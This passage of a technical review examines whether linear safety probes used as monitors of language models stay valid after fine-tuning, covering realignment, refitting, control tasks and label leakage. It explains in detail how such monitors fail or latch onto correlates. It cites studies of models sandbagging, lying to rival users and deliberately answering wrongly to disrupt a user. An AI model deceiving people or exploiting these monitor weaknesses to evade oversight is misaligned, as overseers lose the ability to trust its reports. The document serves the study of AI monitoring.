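| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Quantisation alone did little harm, so the shift in activations seems to come from the training. Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, and nearly the same cells failed either way. Three safety adapters trained from different random seeds gave similar results, with median changes within 0.024 of each other.

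The monitors differed even more than the updates.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (personal information in the text) | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantised models, which hardly ever caused a drop. Among the fine-tuned models alone, at least 82% of the privacy cells fell by 0.05 or more. Duan suggests that privacy probes read fine details of the text, which may lie in directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the adapters were also trained specifically to rewrite text without personal information.

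Part of the sevenfold gap between privacy and refusal comes from the AUROC scale. Under the round-cloud formula from the previous section, a probe that starts at 0.993 must lose more than a third of its class separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 must lose only about a fifth.

The refusal monitor's name is also misleading. Its labels come from XSTest and record whether a prompt is safe or unsafe, which is a property of the text. They don't record whether either model refused. Duan takes the monitor's stability as a sign that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily make the matching monitor stale, but the result provides little evidence about probes for refusal itself.

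Duan's retrained probes, tested in 42 cells, recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen ones had lost.

The realignment experiment covered 216 cells. Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts kept apart from the test data. In 105 cells, the frozen probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111: 51 for privacy, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for refusal. Using random rotations or shuffled pairs instead made the probes perform much worse than leaving them frozen.

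The perfect record is less impressive because the criterion was lenient. A repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71, having recovered only 0.06 of the 0.30 it lost.

The actual scores were much better than that. Updates had cut the AUROC of the frozen privacy probes by 0.13 to 0.15. Realignment raised it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models. The harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Duan describes the privacy figures as the best label-free results, so they may be slightly inflated if they were picked from several maps. Shire and Kim point out that Duan doesn't say how the maps were fitted, which makes it hard to judge how flexible they were.

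Shire and Kim's own realignments can't confirm the repair rate. None of their frozen probes had lost enough AUROC to need repairing.

### Drift that a map can undo, and collapse that it can't

Dingeto studied much smaller models, using texts whose true content is known. The main experiments used eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on 120,000 stories. A template generated each story by filling slots, such as a name, a place or an object, with randomly chosen words. Dingeto then used probes to predict those words from the activations.

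Probes fitted to an earlier checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. They also failed on models trained from a different random seed. Dingeto then fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a shift) on about 7,000 pairs of activations. The map restored the probes to their original performance in all nine cases, three across checkpoints and six across seeds.

Dingeto also tested how much freedom the map needed. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it required changes beyond rotation in 16 to 64 independent directions, out of 256. These results cover only one pair of checkpoints and two pairs of seeds, but they suggest that an orthogonal map can fail even when the information has survived.

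The random slots make this result more convincing as evidence that the probe still tracks the same property. A story's name gives little or no information about its place, so a map is unlikely to have restored the place probe by using the name. In Duan's natural prompts, the target properties have many correlates that a map could use in this way.

In another of Dingeto's experiments, training removed information from the model's activations. A separate system described each activation in words and then tried to rebuild it from the description. Dingeto trained the model to bring its activations closer to these reconstructions, which left out much of the detail, so the activations lost that detail too. New probes failed along with the old ones, and no map could have helped. The model predicted text as well as before, so a check on ordinary performance would have missed the loss.

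Information can also fade under plain language-model training. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, with extra classifiers that made selected words easy to read from its activations. Fresh probes detected those words with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of fine-tuning without the extra classifiers, new probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps they reached 0.79 to 0.81. Probes on a control model that never had the extra classifiers scored 0.77 to 0.79. AUROCs for words outside the selected set stayed at about 0.80 throughout.

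This was a single run with artificially added information, but it still shows why a developer should fit a new probe even when planning to keep the old one. If both the realigned probe and the new probe do badly, the layer has probably lost the information.

### Using anchors instead of a fitted map

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of anchor texts, usually 300. The probe takes these angles as input instead of the raw activation. To apply the same probe to a new model, the developer runs the same anchor texts through that model and doesn't need to fit a map.

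Rotating the activations or stretching them all by the same factor doesn't change the angles, but shifting them or stretching them unevenly does. The probe must also use anchors from the start, so an existing probe has to be retrained on the old model before this method can be used.

After model updates, anchored probes kept their performance better than standard ones. They also worked across separately trained models, though unevenly. Probes predicting the correct answer to two-choice MMLU questions scored 0.962 on the model they were trained on and 0.959 on others. On TruthfulQA, scores fell from 0.891 on the original model to 0.725 on others. Probes trained directly on each model did well on TruthfulQA, so the answer was still readable, but not with the transferred probe, and a fitted map can fail in the same way.

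### A reference for judging the refit

For checking whether a refit probe still tracks the same property, the main advantage of a realigned probe is that it uses no new labels. The old probe's training defined the property, and realignment is meant to preserve that definition. A refit probe can learn to rely on a leak or a new correlate in the refit data, but a realigned probe is not fitted to those labels. The developer can therefore compare the refit probe against the realigned one, starting with AUROC.

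| Frozen | Realigned | Refit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The old direction still separates the classes |
| Low | High | High | The activations moved, but the old distinction survived |
| Low | Low | High | The map is inadequate, or the refit probe reads something else |
| Low | Low | Low | The layer has lost the information |

Even when all three scores are high, the realigned and refit probes could track different properties, so they also need to be compared on individual inputs.

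The realigned probe also splits the benefit of refitting into two parts:

refit − frozen = (realigned − frozen) + (refit − realigned)

Part of the improvement from refitting comes from correcting for movement in the activations. The rest comes from the new labels and deserves more suspicion. It may reflect a correlate of the property, but it may equally reflect an imperfect map between the old and new activations, or a change in noise that makes different weights optimal. In Duan's privacy results, realignment alone returned the probes to about their original AUROC, leaving little lost performance to recover with new labels.

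Tsatsos's experiments show why the split would be useful. He compared frozen probes from the base model with probes refit on each successor model, using the same prompts and labels.

| Base model | Distilled, frozen | Distilled, refit | Instruction-tuned, frozen | Instruction-tuned, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
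| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The refit probes did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.033. They had no more labels than the frozen probes, so the improvement must come from the new activations. Tsatsos did not realign the old probes, so the gain could reflect either a clearer representation of harmfulness or a correlate that became easier to read.

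The realigned and refit weights are also in the same coordinate system, so one can calculate the angle between them directly. Varshney's warning about sampling noise still applies. He notes that one study reported a cosine of 0.996 for a refusal direction after quantisation without giving the number of prompts, which makes the figure impossible to interpret. The cosine between two refit probes trained on separate halves of the data is a useful baseline.

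### What a realigned probe can get wrong

Even a perfectly realigned probe carries over the old probe's mistakes. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. So if a refit probe disagrees with the realigned one, the refit may be the better detector.

A probe from a checkpoint early in training would be a poor standard for later checkpoints. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, truth probes trained on a million labels had an error of 0.286 on OLMo-3 7B after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of its first training stage, and 0.111 on the released base model.

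Realignment is also riskier for model-state properties than for text properties. Suppose a probe detects whether a model is about to refuse. The old model answered questions about medicine doses, but the fine-tuned model refuses them. For each dose question among the alignment texts, the map has to turn the new model's activation, which precedes a refusal, into the old model's activation, which preceded an answer. If the map is flexible enough to do this, the realigned probe predicts what the old model would have done and misses the new model's refusal. Text properties avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model.

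A developer can reduce this risk by fitting the map without texts on which fine-tuning was meant to change the model's behaviour. The developer can then test the map on those texts. If its estimates are much worse there than elsewhere, the model's internal state has probably changed on those texts.

A flexible map can also replace a lost property with a correlate. The alignment texts have no labels, but the old activations do much the same job, because the map learns to predict them from whatever the new model still represents. Take the earlier example, in which harmfulness and refusal matched on 980 of 1,000 requests. Suppose the new model has lost its representation of harmfulness and kept only refusal. Code each property as +1 or −1. The least-squares estimate of harmfulness is then

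estimated harmfulness = 0.96 × refusal

The realigned probe would be tracking refusal, but its AUROC of 0.98 on these requests would lead the developer to conclude that the model's representation of harmfulness had survived fine-tuning. Controls with random maps and shuffled pairs would not reveal the error, because both would fail as expected.

An orthogonal map has less freedom to make this substitution, but it could still send the refusal direction to the old harmfulness direction. It is safer to use alignment texts on which the two properties often differ, such as successful jailbreaks and harmless requests that the model refuses. If the properties matched on only half of the texts, the coefficient would fall from 0.96 to zero. The realigned probe would then do no better than guessing, correctly showing that the harmfulness information was gone.

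## Why high accuracy after refitting does not identify the property

A refit probe can end up tracking a correlate instead of the target property even more easily than a realigned probe can. A high score doesn't rule this out, because a linear probe can fit almost any labels on its training prompts, held-out prompts from the same source contain the same correlates, and a probe can score high even on an untrained model.

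### Why training accuracy shows nothing

Suppose a developer refits a probe on 700 labelled prompts, each with an activation vector of 3,584 numbers. To score every harmful prompt +1 and every harmless one −1, the probe's weights must satisfy 700 linear equations. With 3,584 weights to choose, a solution exists for any labels, even ones chosen by coin flips, as long as no activation vector is a weighted sum of the others.

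Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the general count. Take n points in d dimensions, in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of ways to label them that a plane through the origin can separate is

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

When n is at most d, this equals 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. A probe's constant b lets the plane miss the origin and adds one to d. The four corners of a square lie in two dimensions, so n is 4 and d is 3 with the constant included, and a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

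Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first n points extends to at least one separable labelling of n + 1 points. It extends to two if a separating plane can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the plane to pass through a point removes one dimension, so C(n, d−1) of the labellings extend to two, and C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).

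The share of possible labelings that a linear probe can fit perfectly falls to one half when the number of prompts reaches twice the number of fitted parameters. A probe with 3,584 weights and a constant would therefore still have an even chance of perfectly fitting coin-flip labels on 7,170 prompts.

Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. Even so, a linear classifier fitted the training labels perfectly in 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset tested in *RAPTOR* (2026). Those were real labels, so the result doesn't measure how well the classifier could fit random ones.

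Cover also showed that when n is at most d, some planes that fit the training data perfectly put a new point on one side, and others put it on the other. The prediction for a new prompt in general position therefore depends on the fitting method, for example whether it prefers small weights, as well as on the 700 labels. Cover's analysis used random labels and left out the tendency of real classes to cluster. Probes do well on new prompts because of this clustering, but activations can cluster by a correlate of the target property as easily as by the property itself.

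### What control tasks can rule out

A developer can estimate how much a probe memorises by fitting it to meaningless labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

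| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network can memorise far more. This is one reason to prefer linear probes.

Selectivity is harder to interpret when the model changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Fine-tuning could therefore change a probe's selectivity just by making individual words easier to recognise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, because a word like "love" always has the same tag, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb.

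Many later studies shuffle the labels and check that the probe falls to chance on held-out data. A probe can pass this check and still track the wrong property. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, made two versions of each of five models, one fine-tuned on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Probes separated the two versions' activations with AUROCs of at least 0.9997 at the best layer, compared with 0.72 to 0.84 for correct and wrong answers before fine-tuning. With shuffled labels, AUROC fell to chance (0.495 to 0.500). But the direction found on the original questions reached only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones.

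Zolfaghari also fine-tuned pairs of models on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes could distinguish the models in each pair too, with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00, so a probe can score almost perfectly by detecting only which training run produced an activation. The direction that separated the models in these pairs was nearly orthogonal to the honesty direction, which Zolfaghari takes as evidence that the two signals are largely distinct. This is weak evidence, because each pair of training runs could easily differ along its own direction.

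A control works better when it preserves a specific correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed hidden states at different positions. Some positions had higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by using only the position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position. They could still be using another correlate that the control did not preserve.

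### Held-out prompts share the correlates

Held-out accuracy guards against memorisation, but developers often create the test set by randomly splitting a single dataset. If the harmful prompts come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, every difference between the collections appears in both the training and test sets.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven chat models in this way. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but they detected only 0% to 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections. These two test sets contained only harmful prompts, so a shift in scores relative to the threshold could explain part of the drop, even if the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

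In a more direct follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, probes on the three models in this test classified 83% to 100% correctly. Evidently, much of what the probes had learned was how harmful requests were worded. Simple word-count classifiers also reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original held-out data.

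Even a perfect score leaves room for a correlate. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let the target T and the correlate N each be 0 or 1, and compare the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Under s₂, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative example scores at most α. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes when N changes and T doesn't. With α = 0.5, switching the correlate N moves s₂ half as far as switching the target T. In experiments, Klein found differences of this kind between real probes of nearly equal accuracy.

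### High scores from a model that has learned nothing

If a high AUROC showed that a model represents harmfulness, an untrained model should score near 0.5. Maruyama and Pace checked this in an exploratory study of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. At each of 39 checkpoints, they used the class direction between harmless and harmful prompts as a probe. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset of unsafe requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca.

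AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, step 0 and step 1,000. At step 0, the weights were still random and the model had not seen any text, so it could not have learned what harm is.

A random network can produce this score because it gives each token its own random vector, and traces of those vectors survive in later activations. A linear probe can therefore learn which words tend to occur in harmful prompts, as a word-count classifier does. Maruyama and Pace tested this by using a language model to rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary. AUROC at the early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose as training continued. When the harmless prompts were made by replacing the dangerous content in harmful ones, the untrained model scored about 0.5 to 0.7.

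The high starting score also depends on the dataset. A probe for the truth of statements about cities started much lower and improved gradually. But the same problem occurs with properties other than harmfulness. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from a network whose upper part was untrained, close to the 97.2% it reached on ELMo.

A developer can run the same check by fitting the probe to a copy of the model with random weights. If the probe scores 0.93 on the copy and 0.95 on the fine-tuned model, most of its performance doesn't require anything the model learned.

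### A worked example with two signals

Fine-tuning adds a further problem because it can change which correlate is easiest to read. Suppose each activation has two coordinates:

a₁ = m_T·t + noise

a₂ = m_N·n + noise

Here t is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and n is +1 if the model is about to refuse and −1 if it isn't. The noise in each coordinate is independent, with standard deviation 1. Half the requests are harmful, and n matches t in 90% of each class. The conflict set is the other 10%, the harmful requests the model answers and the harmless ones it refuses.

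Before fine-tuning, harmfulness is the stronger signal, with m_T = 1.4 and m_N = 0.5. Fine-tuning trains the model to refuse more decisively, which changes the values to m_T = 1 and m_N = 3.

The developer fits the probe by linear discriminant analysis, which uses the formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) from earlier. Within the harmful class, the average of a₁ is m_T and the average of a₂ is 0.9m_N − 0.1m_N = 0.8m_N. The variance of a₁ is 1. The variance of a₂ is 1 + 0.36m_N², because n itself varies within the class. Up to an overall scale, the weights are

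w = (m_T, 0.8m_N / (1 + 0.36m_N²))

This gives (1.4, 0.37) before fine-tuning and (1, 0.57) after. Multiplying each weight by its signal strength shows how far each property moves the score.

| Probe | Effect of harmfulness | Effect of refusal | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, conflict set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe, old model | ±1.96 | ±0.18 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| Refit probe, new model | ±1.00 | ±1.70 | 0.972 | 0.195 |
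| Old weights, new model | ±1.40 | ±1.10 | 0.975 | 0.615 |
| Harmfulness only, new model | ±1.00 | 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

In the third row, we assume that fine-tuning may also have rotated the activations and that an orthogonal map has undone any rotation, so the old weights apply unchanged.

The refit probe's AUROC depends on three kinds of harmful–harmless pair. The noise in the probe's scores has a standard deviation of 1.149, so the probe correctly orders a pair whose average scores differ by g with probability Φ(g / (1.149√2)).

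| Pair | Share of pairs | g | Chance of correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matches harmfulness in both | 81% | 5.40 | 0.9996 |
| It matches in one | 18% | 2.00 | 0.891 |
| It matches in neither | 1% | −1.40 | 0.195 |

The weighted average is 0.972. The refit probe usually ranks harmless requests above harmful ones on the conflict set, but those pairs make up only 1% of the total, so overall AUROC has fallen by just 0.008. On a test set of 1,000 requests, the standard error of each AUROC would be about 0.005, and a developer could easily dismiss the change as noise.

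Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC would rule out the one the developer wants. That probe reads only harmfulness, and it has the lowest overall score of the three on the new model.

### Why refitting favours the strengthened signal

The refit probe tracks refusal because refusal has become the better predictor of the labels. Before fine-tuning, the first coordinate, which encodes the target property, classifies 92% of requests correctly on its own, and the second, which encodes refusal, classifies 65%. After fine-tuning, the figures are 84% and 90%. Fitting uses only activations and labels, so it does not favor a noisy measure of the target over a clean measure of refusal, which matches the target in nine requests out of ten.

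The weaker harmfulness signal also contributes to the reversal. If m_T had stayed at 1.4 while m_N rose to 3, the refit probe would have scored 0.60 on the conflict set, a large drop but still above chance. Most probes use penalties on large weights, which tend to add to the effect because a strong signal needs only a small weight.

The size of the failure depends on the fitting method. Logistic regression without a penalty would give refusal about a third of the weight it gives harmfulness, compared with 0.57 for the discriminant. By numerical approximation, its accuracy would be about 0.976 overall and 0.48 on the conflict set. The conflict-set score is close to chance, rather than below chance like the discriminant's, but still far below the old probe's 0.959.

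The old weights score 0.615 on the conflict set, which is better than either refit but still much lower than their earlier score. They always put a small weight on refusal, which had little effect while the refusal signal was weak. When that signal grew sixfold, so did its effect on the score.

### Two perfect probes that disagree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) found a similar split in real language models. In the paper's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted there could be reading either. On rival trials, they are always opposite.

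Jayabahu ran Llama-3.1-8B with 15 different system prompts, fitted a truth probe on ally trials under one of them, and applied it unchanged (the frozen probe) under the other 14. Jayabahu also refitted the probe under each prompt. Under one prompt, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the refit probe had 0.080. Across the 14 prompts, the frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000 and the refit probes' from 0.080 to 1.000.

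This shows that refitting can make a model appear to have changed when a fixed probe detects little change. The model's weights were identical throughout, so the result doesn't show how often fine-tuning causes such a split.

Jayabahu also trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial tested. Probes fitted on ally trials averaged 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, but probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The true bit could therefore still be decoded, and the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide it. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the result may not carry over to facts that a model has to infer.

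### What accuracy does establish

A probe with low accuracy is useless whatever it tracks. High accuracy is also necessary evidence that a probe tracks the target property, because if a refit with enough labels fails, neither the property nor any close correlate is linearly readable at that layer and position.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Because the refitted probe's score also fell, some of the information had probably become harder for a linear probe to read.

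The property could in principle survive fine-tuning in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested for this in one case where a linear probe scored only 0.560, and a small neural network did no better, scoring 0.525.

A high score can also rule out some explanations. If a yes-or-no correlate matches the target in a share r of each class, a probe that perfectly reads only that correlate has an AUROC of r. In the worked example r is 0.90, so the refit probe, at 0.972, must still read harmfulness to some extent. The same reasoning applies to word-based cues. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier that Tsatsos tried reached 0.728, while the probes on the base models reached 0.878 to 0.931, so the probes were using something that this classifier missed.

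This argument weakens as the correlate matches the target more closely. In the earlier example, refusal matched harmfulness on 98% of requests, so a probe that detected only refusal could reach 98% accuracy, and few harmfulness probes score higher.

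## Choosing data and labels for the refit without leakage

A refit probe learns whatever best predicts its labels, so a developer controls what it detects mainly by choosing the texts and labels. Label leakage is information in this data that lets a probe predict the label without detecting the target property. The held-out test set usually contains the same information. Fine-tuning can also make old labels wrong, and it leaves traces in the activations that a probe can use instead of the target property.

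### Which old labels still hold

Old labels for a property of the text, such as harmfulness, remain valid after fine-tuning. But a label such as "the model believes this statement" applies to only one checkpoint, because fine-tuning can change what the model believes.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 documents presenting a false claim as true, for example that 450°F is the standard temperature for baking cakes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts, then fitted a truth probe to the fine-tuned model using general-knowledge questions unrelated to the claim. For most of the claims they implanted, the probe classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

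The statement about cakes is still false, so its label needs to change only if the probe is meant to track what the model believes rather than what is true. Suppose a developer has 1,000 statements, half of them true, and the old model believed exactly the true ones. Fine-tuning then makes the model believe 50 of the false ones. Against the old labels, a probe that reads the new model's beliefs perfectly would score only 95%, while a probe that reads factual truth would score 100%. Refitting on those labels would therefore favour the truth probe even if the developer wanted to track belief.

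New belief labels have to come from the new model's behaviour. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, describes one method. The researchers first asked models a question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. They then asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play, and treated an answer that contradicted the recorded belief as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with access to the correct answers, which changed about 25% of the labels.

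A careful, neutral question may not show what the model believes in another context. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, but not when the prompt instead told it to pretend. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed its belief, so "I am Qwen" was not a lie. Slocum and colleagues' model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. A developer should therefore phrase each question in several ways, ask it in contexts close to the probe's own, and drop statements on which the answers conflict.

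A prompt that makes one model lie may have a different effect on another. Smith and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B a question about viruses and warned it that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong answer and then openly explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A labelling rule that counts every wrong answer as deception would mislabel these responses. A developer should read a sample of the fine-tuned model's responses before reusing such a rule.

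### Recorded text or the new model's own outputs

For a text property, recorded text is the better choice. Both models process the same words, so a difference between their probes can't come from a difference in the inputs.

Recorded transcripts of a behaviour such as lying usually contain lies written by a person or another model. A model reading one of these lies may not be in the same state as when it lies itself. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tests the alternative of collecting pairs of honest and deceptive answers from the model about to be fine-tuned. Another language model checked the answers, and about 90% of the prompts produced a usable pair.

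This is closer to the model's natural behaviour but not the same, because the lies came from prompts designed to induce them and the checking step kept only answers that fitted the intended label. The prompts that produced no pair may well include the hardest cases, such as those where the lie was too subtle for the checker to recognise.

It makes sense to use both recorded texts and fresh outputs from the new model. Recorded texts allow a direct comparison of the old and new probes, while fresh outputs show whether the refit probe works on the new model's behavior. The fresh outputs should also be run through the old model. If a probe fitted to the old model's activations separates the new model's lies from its honest answers as well as the refit probe does, the label can be read from the transcript, and the refit probe's score is not evidence that it detects the state of lying.

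### Leakage routes and their checks

| Leak | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The context announces the behaviour | Only the deceptive examples have a system prompt telling the model to lie | Remove the words that give it away, run the model again and compare scores |
| The classes come from different sources | Harmful prompts from a safety benchmark, harmless ones from a general instruction dataset | Hold out whole sources and fit a text-only baseline |
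| The classes have different formats | Multiple-choice questions in one class, chat messages in the other | Put every format in both classes |
| The activations come from different checkpoints | Lies from the fine-tuned model, honest answers from the original | Run both classes through one checkpoint |
| The probe data overlaps with the fine-tuning data | The model trained on the harmful prompts but not the harmless ones | Compare scores for familiar and unfamiliar texts within each class |
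| A judge labels from the words the probe reads | The judge marks an answer as deceptive if the reasoning mentions hiding something | Give the judge evidence that the probe doesn't get |

### Words that announce the behaviour

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, measured the first kind of leak for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

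A second test used models trained to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 (close to chance) for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. Part of this difference could come from the training, which may have produced the behaviour through a different internal state. The filtering results also show a drop, and they don't depend on that extra training.

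To filter out the revealing words, the developer has to delete them from the text and run the model again. Leaving their activations out of the probe's input is not enough, because the activations at later words still carry information about them. For a model-state property, however, deleting the instruction to lie leaves a false answer with no reason for it, and the model may no longer be in the state the label describes. A fall in AUROC then shows that the original score depended on the instruction, but not whether the probe was detecting the instruction itself or the state it produced.

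For text properties, *The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger effect. Removing highly predictive words reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, so these probes mostly ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones. The edited prompts probably still contained cues, which now predicted the wrong label. The paper also uses a cleaner check, which is to write harmless and harmful prompts with the same vocabulary, as XSTest does with "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

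### Different sources and formats

The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on separate collections of harmful and harmless prompts relied heavily on phrasing. Two of their other results suggest that the models could recognise harm, but the training data let the probes succeed without using that ability. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already classified 94% to 98% of held-out prompts correctly. And when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset.

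Format causes similar trouble for probes of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Test prompts tend to be multiple-choice questions and ordinary prompts tend to be chat. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| | Benchmark format | Conversational format |
|---|---|---|
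| Evaluation | Questions from standard benchmarks | Opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning test |
| Ordinary use | Real chat requests, rewritten as benchmark questions | Real chat requests |

Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the chat requests, because the typical benchmark question was originally about twice as long. She trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, and a second on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

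| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary chat | Chat rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe responded to the layout of the chat requests rather than their style. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe's output.

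Some of the rewritten requests accidentally included a filled-in answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the first probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, compared with 94% to 95% afterwards. A leak can therefore hide a probe's dependence on a correlate as well as inflate its score.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. All the ordinary prompts came from one collection of chats, and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets. The test prompts were a random fifth of the same data, so the probe could have done well by recognising the chat collection, even after the rewriting. Balancing the formats removed one leak, but only a test on prompts from new sources could show whether the probe had learned to recognise evaluation.

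### Different wordings of the same concept

Even with matched formats, a probe's direction can depend on how the developer words the contrast. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, combined them into 36 contrasts, and wrapped each contrast around the same tasks. Noël then calculated the class direction for every contrast in each of ten models.

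Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Two from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. By comparison, Tsatsos found that fine-tuning turned the harmfulness direction by at most 35 degrees. The angles aren't strictly comparable because the concepts and models differ, but a developer who changes the wording between the old probe and the refit could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in the model.

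Adding more tasks with the same wording wouldn't help, because the direction is already almost constant across tasks. Averaging over wordings would. If directions from any two wordings have cosine c, and one averages k of them, the expected cosine with the average of k other wordings is roughly

kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

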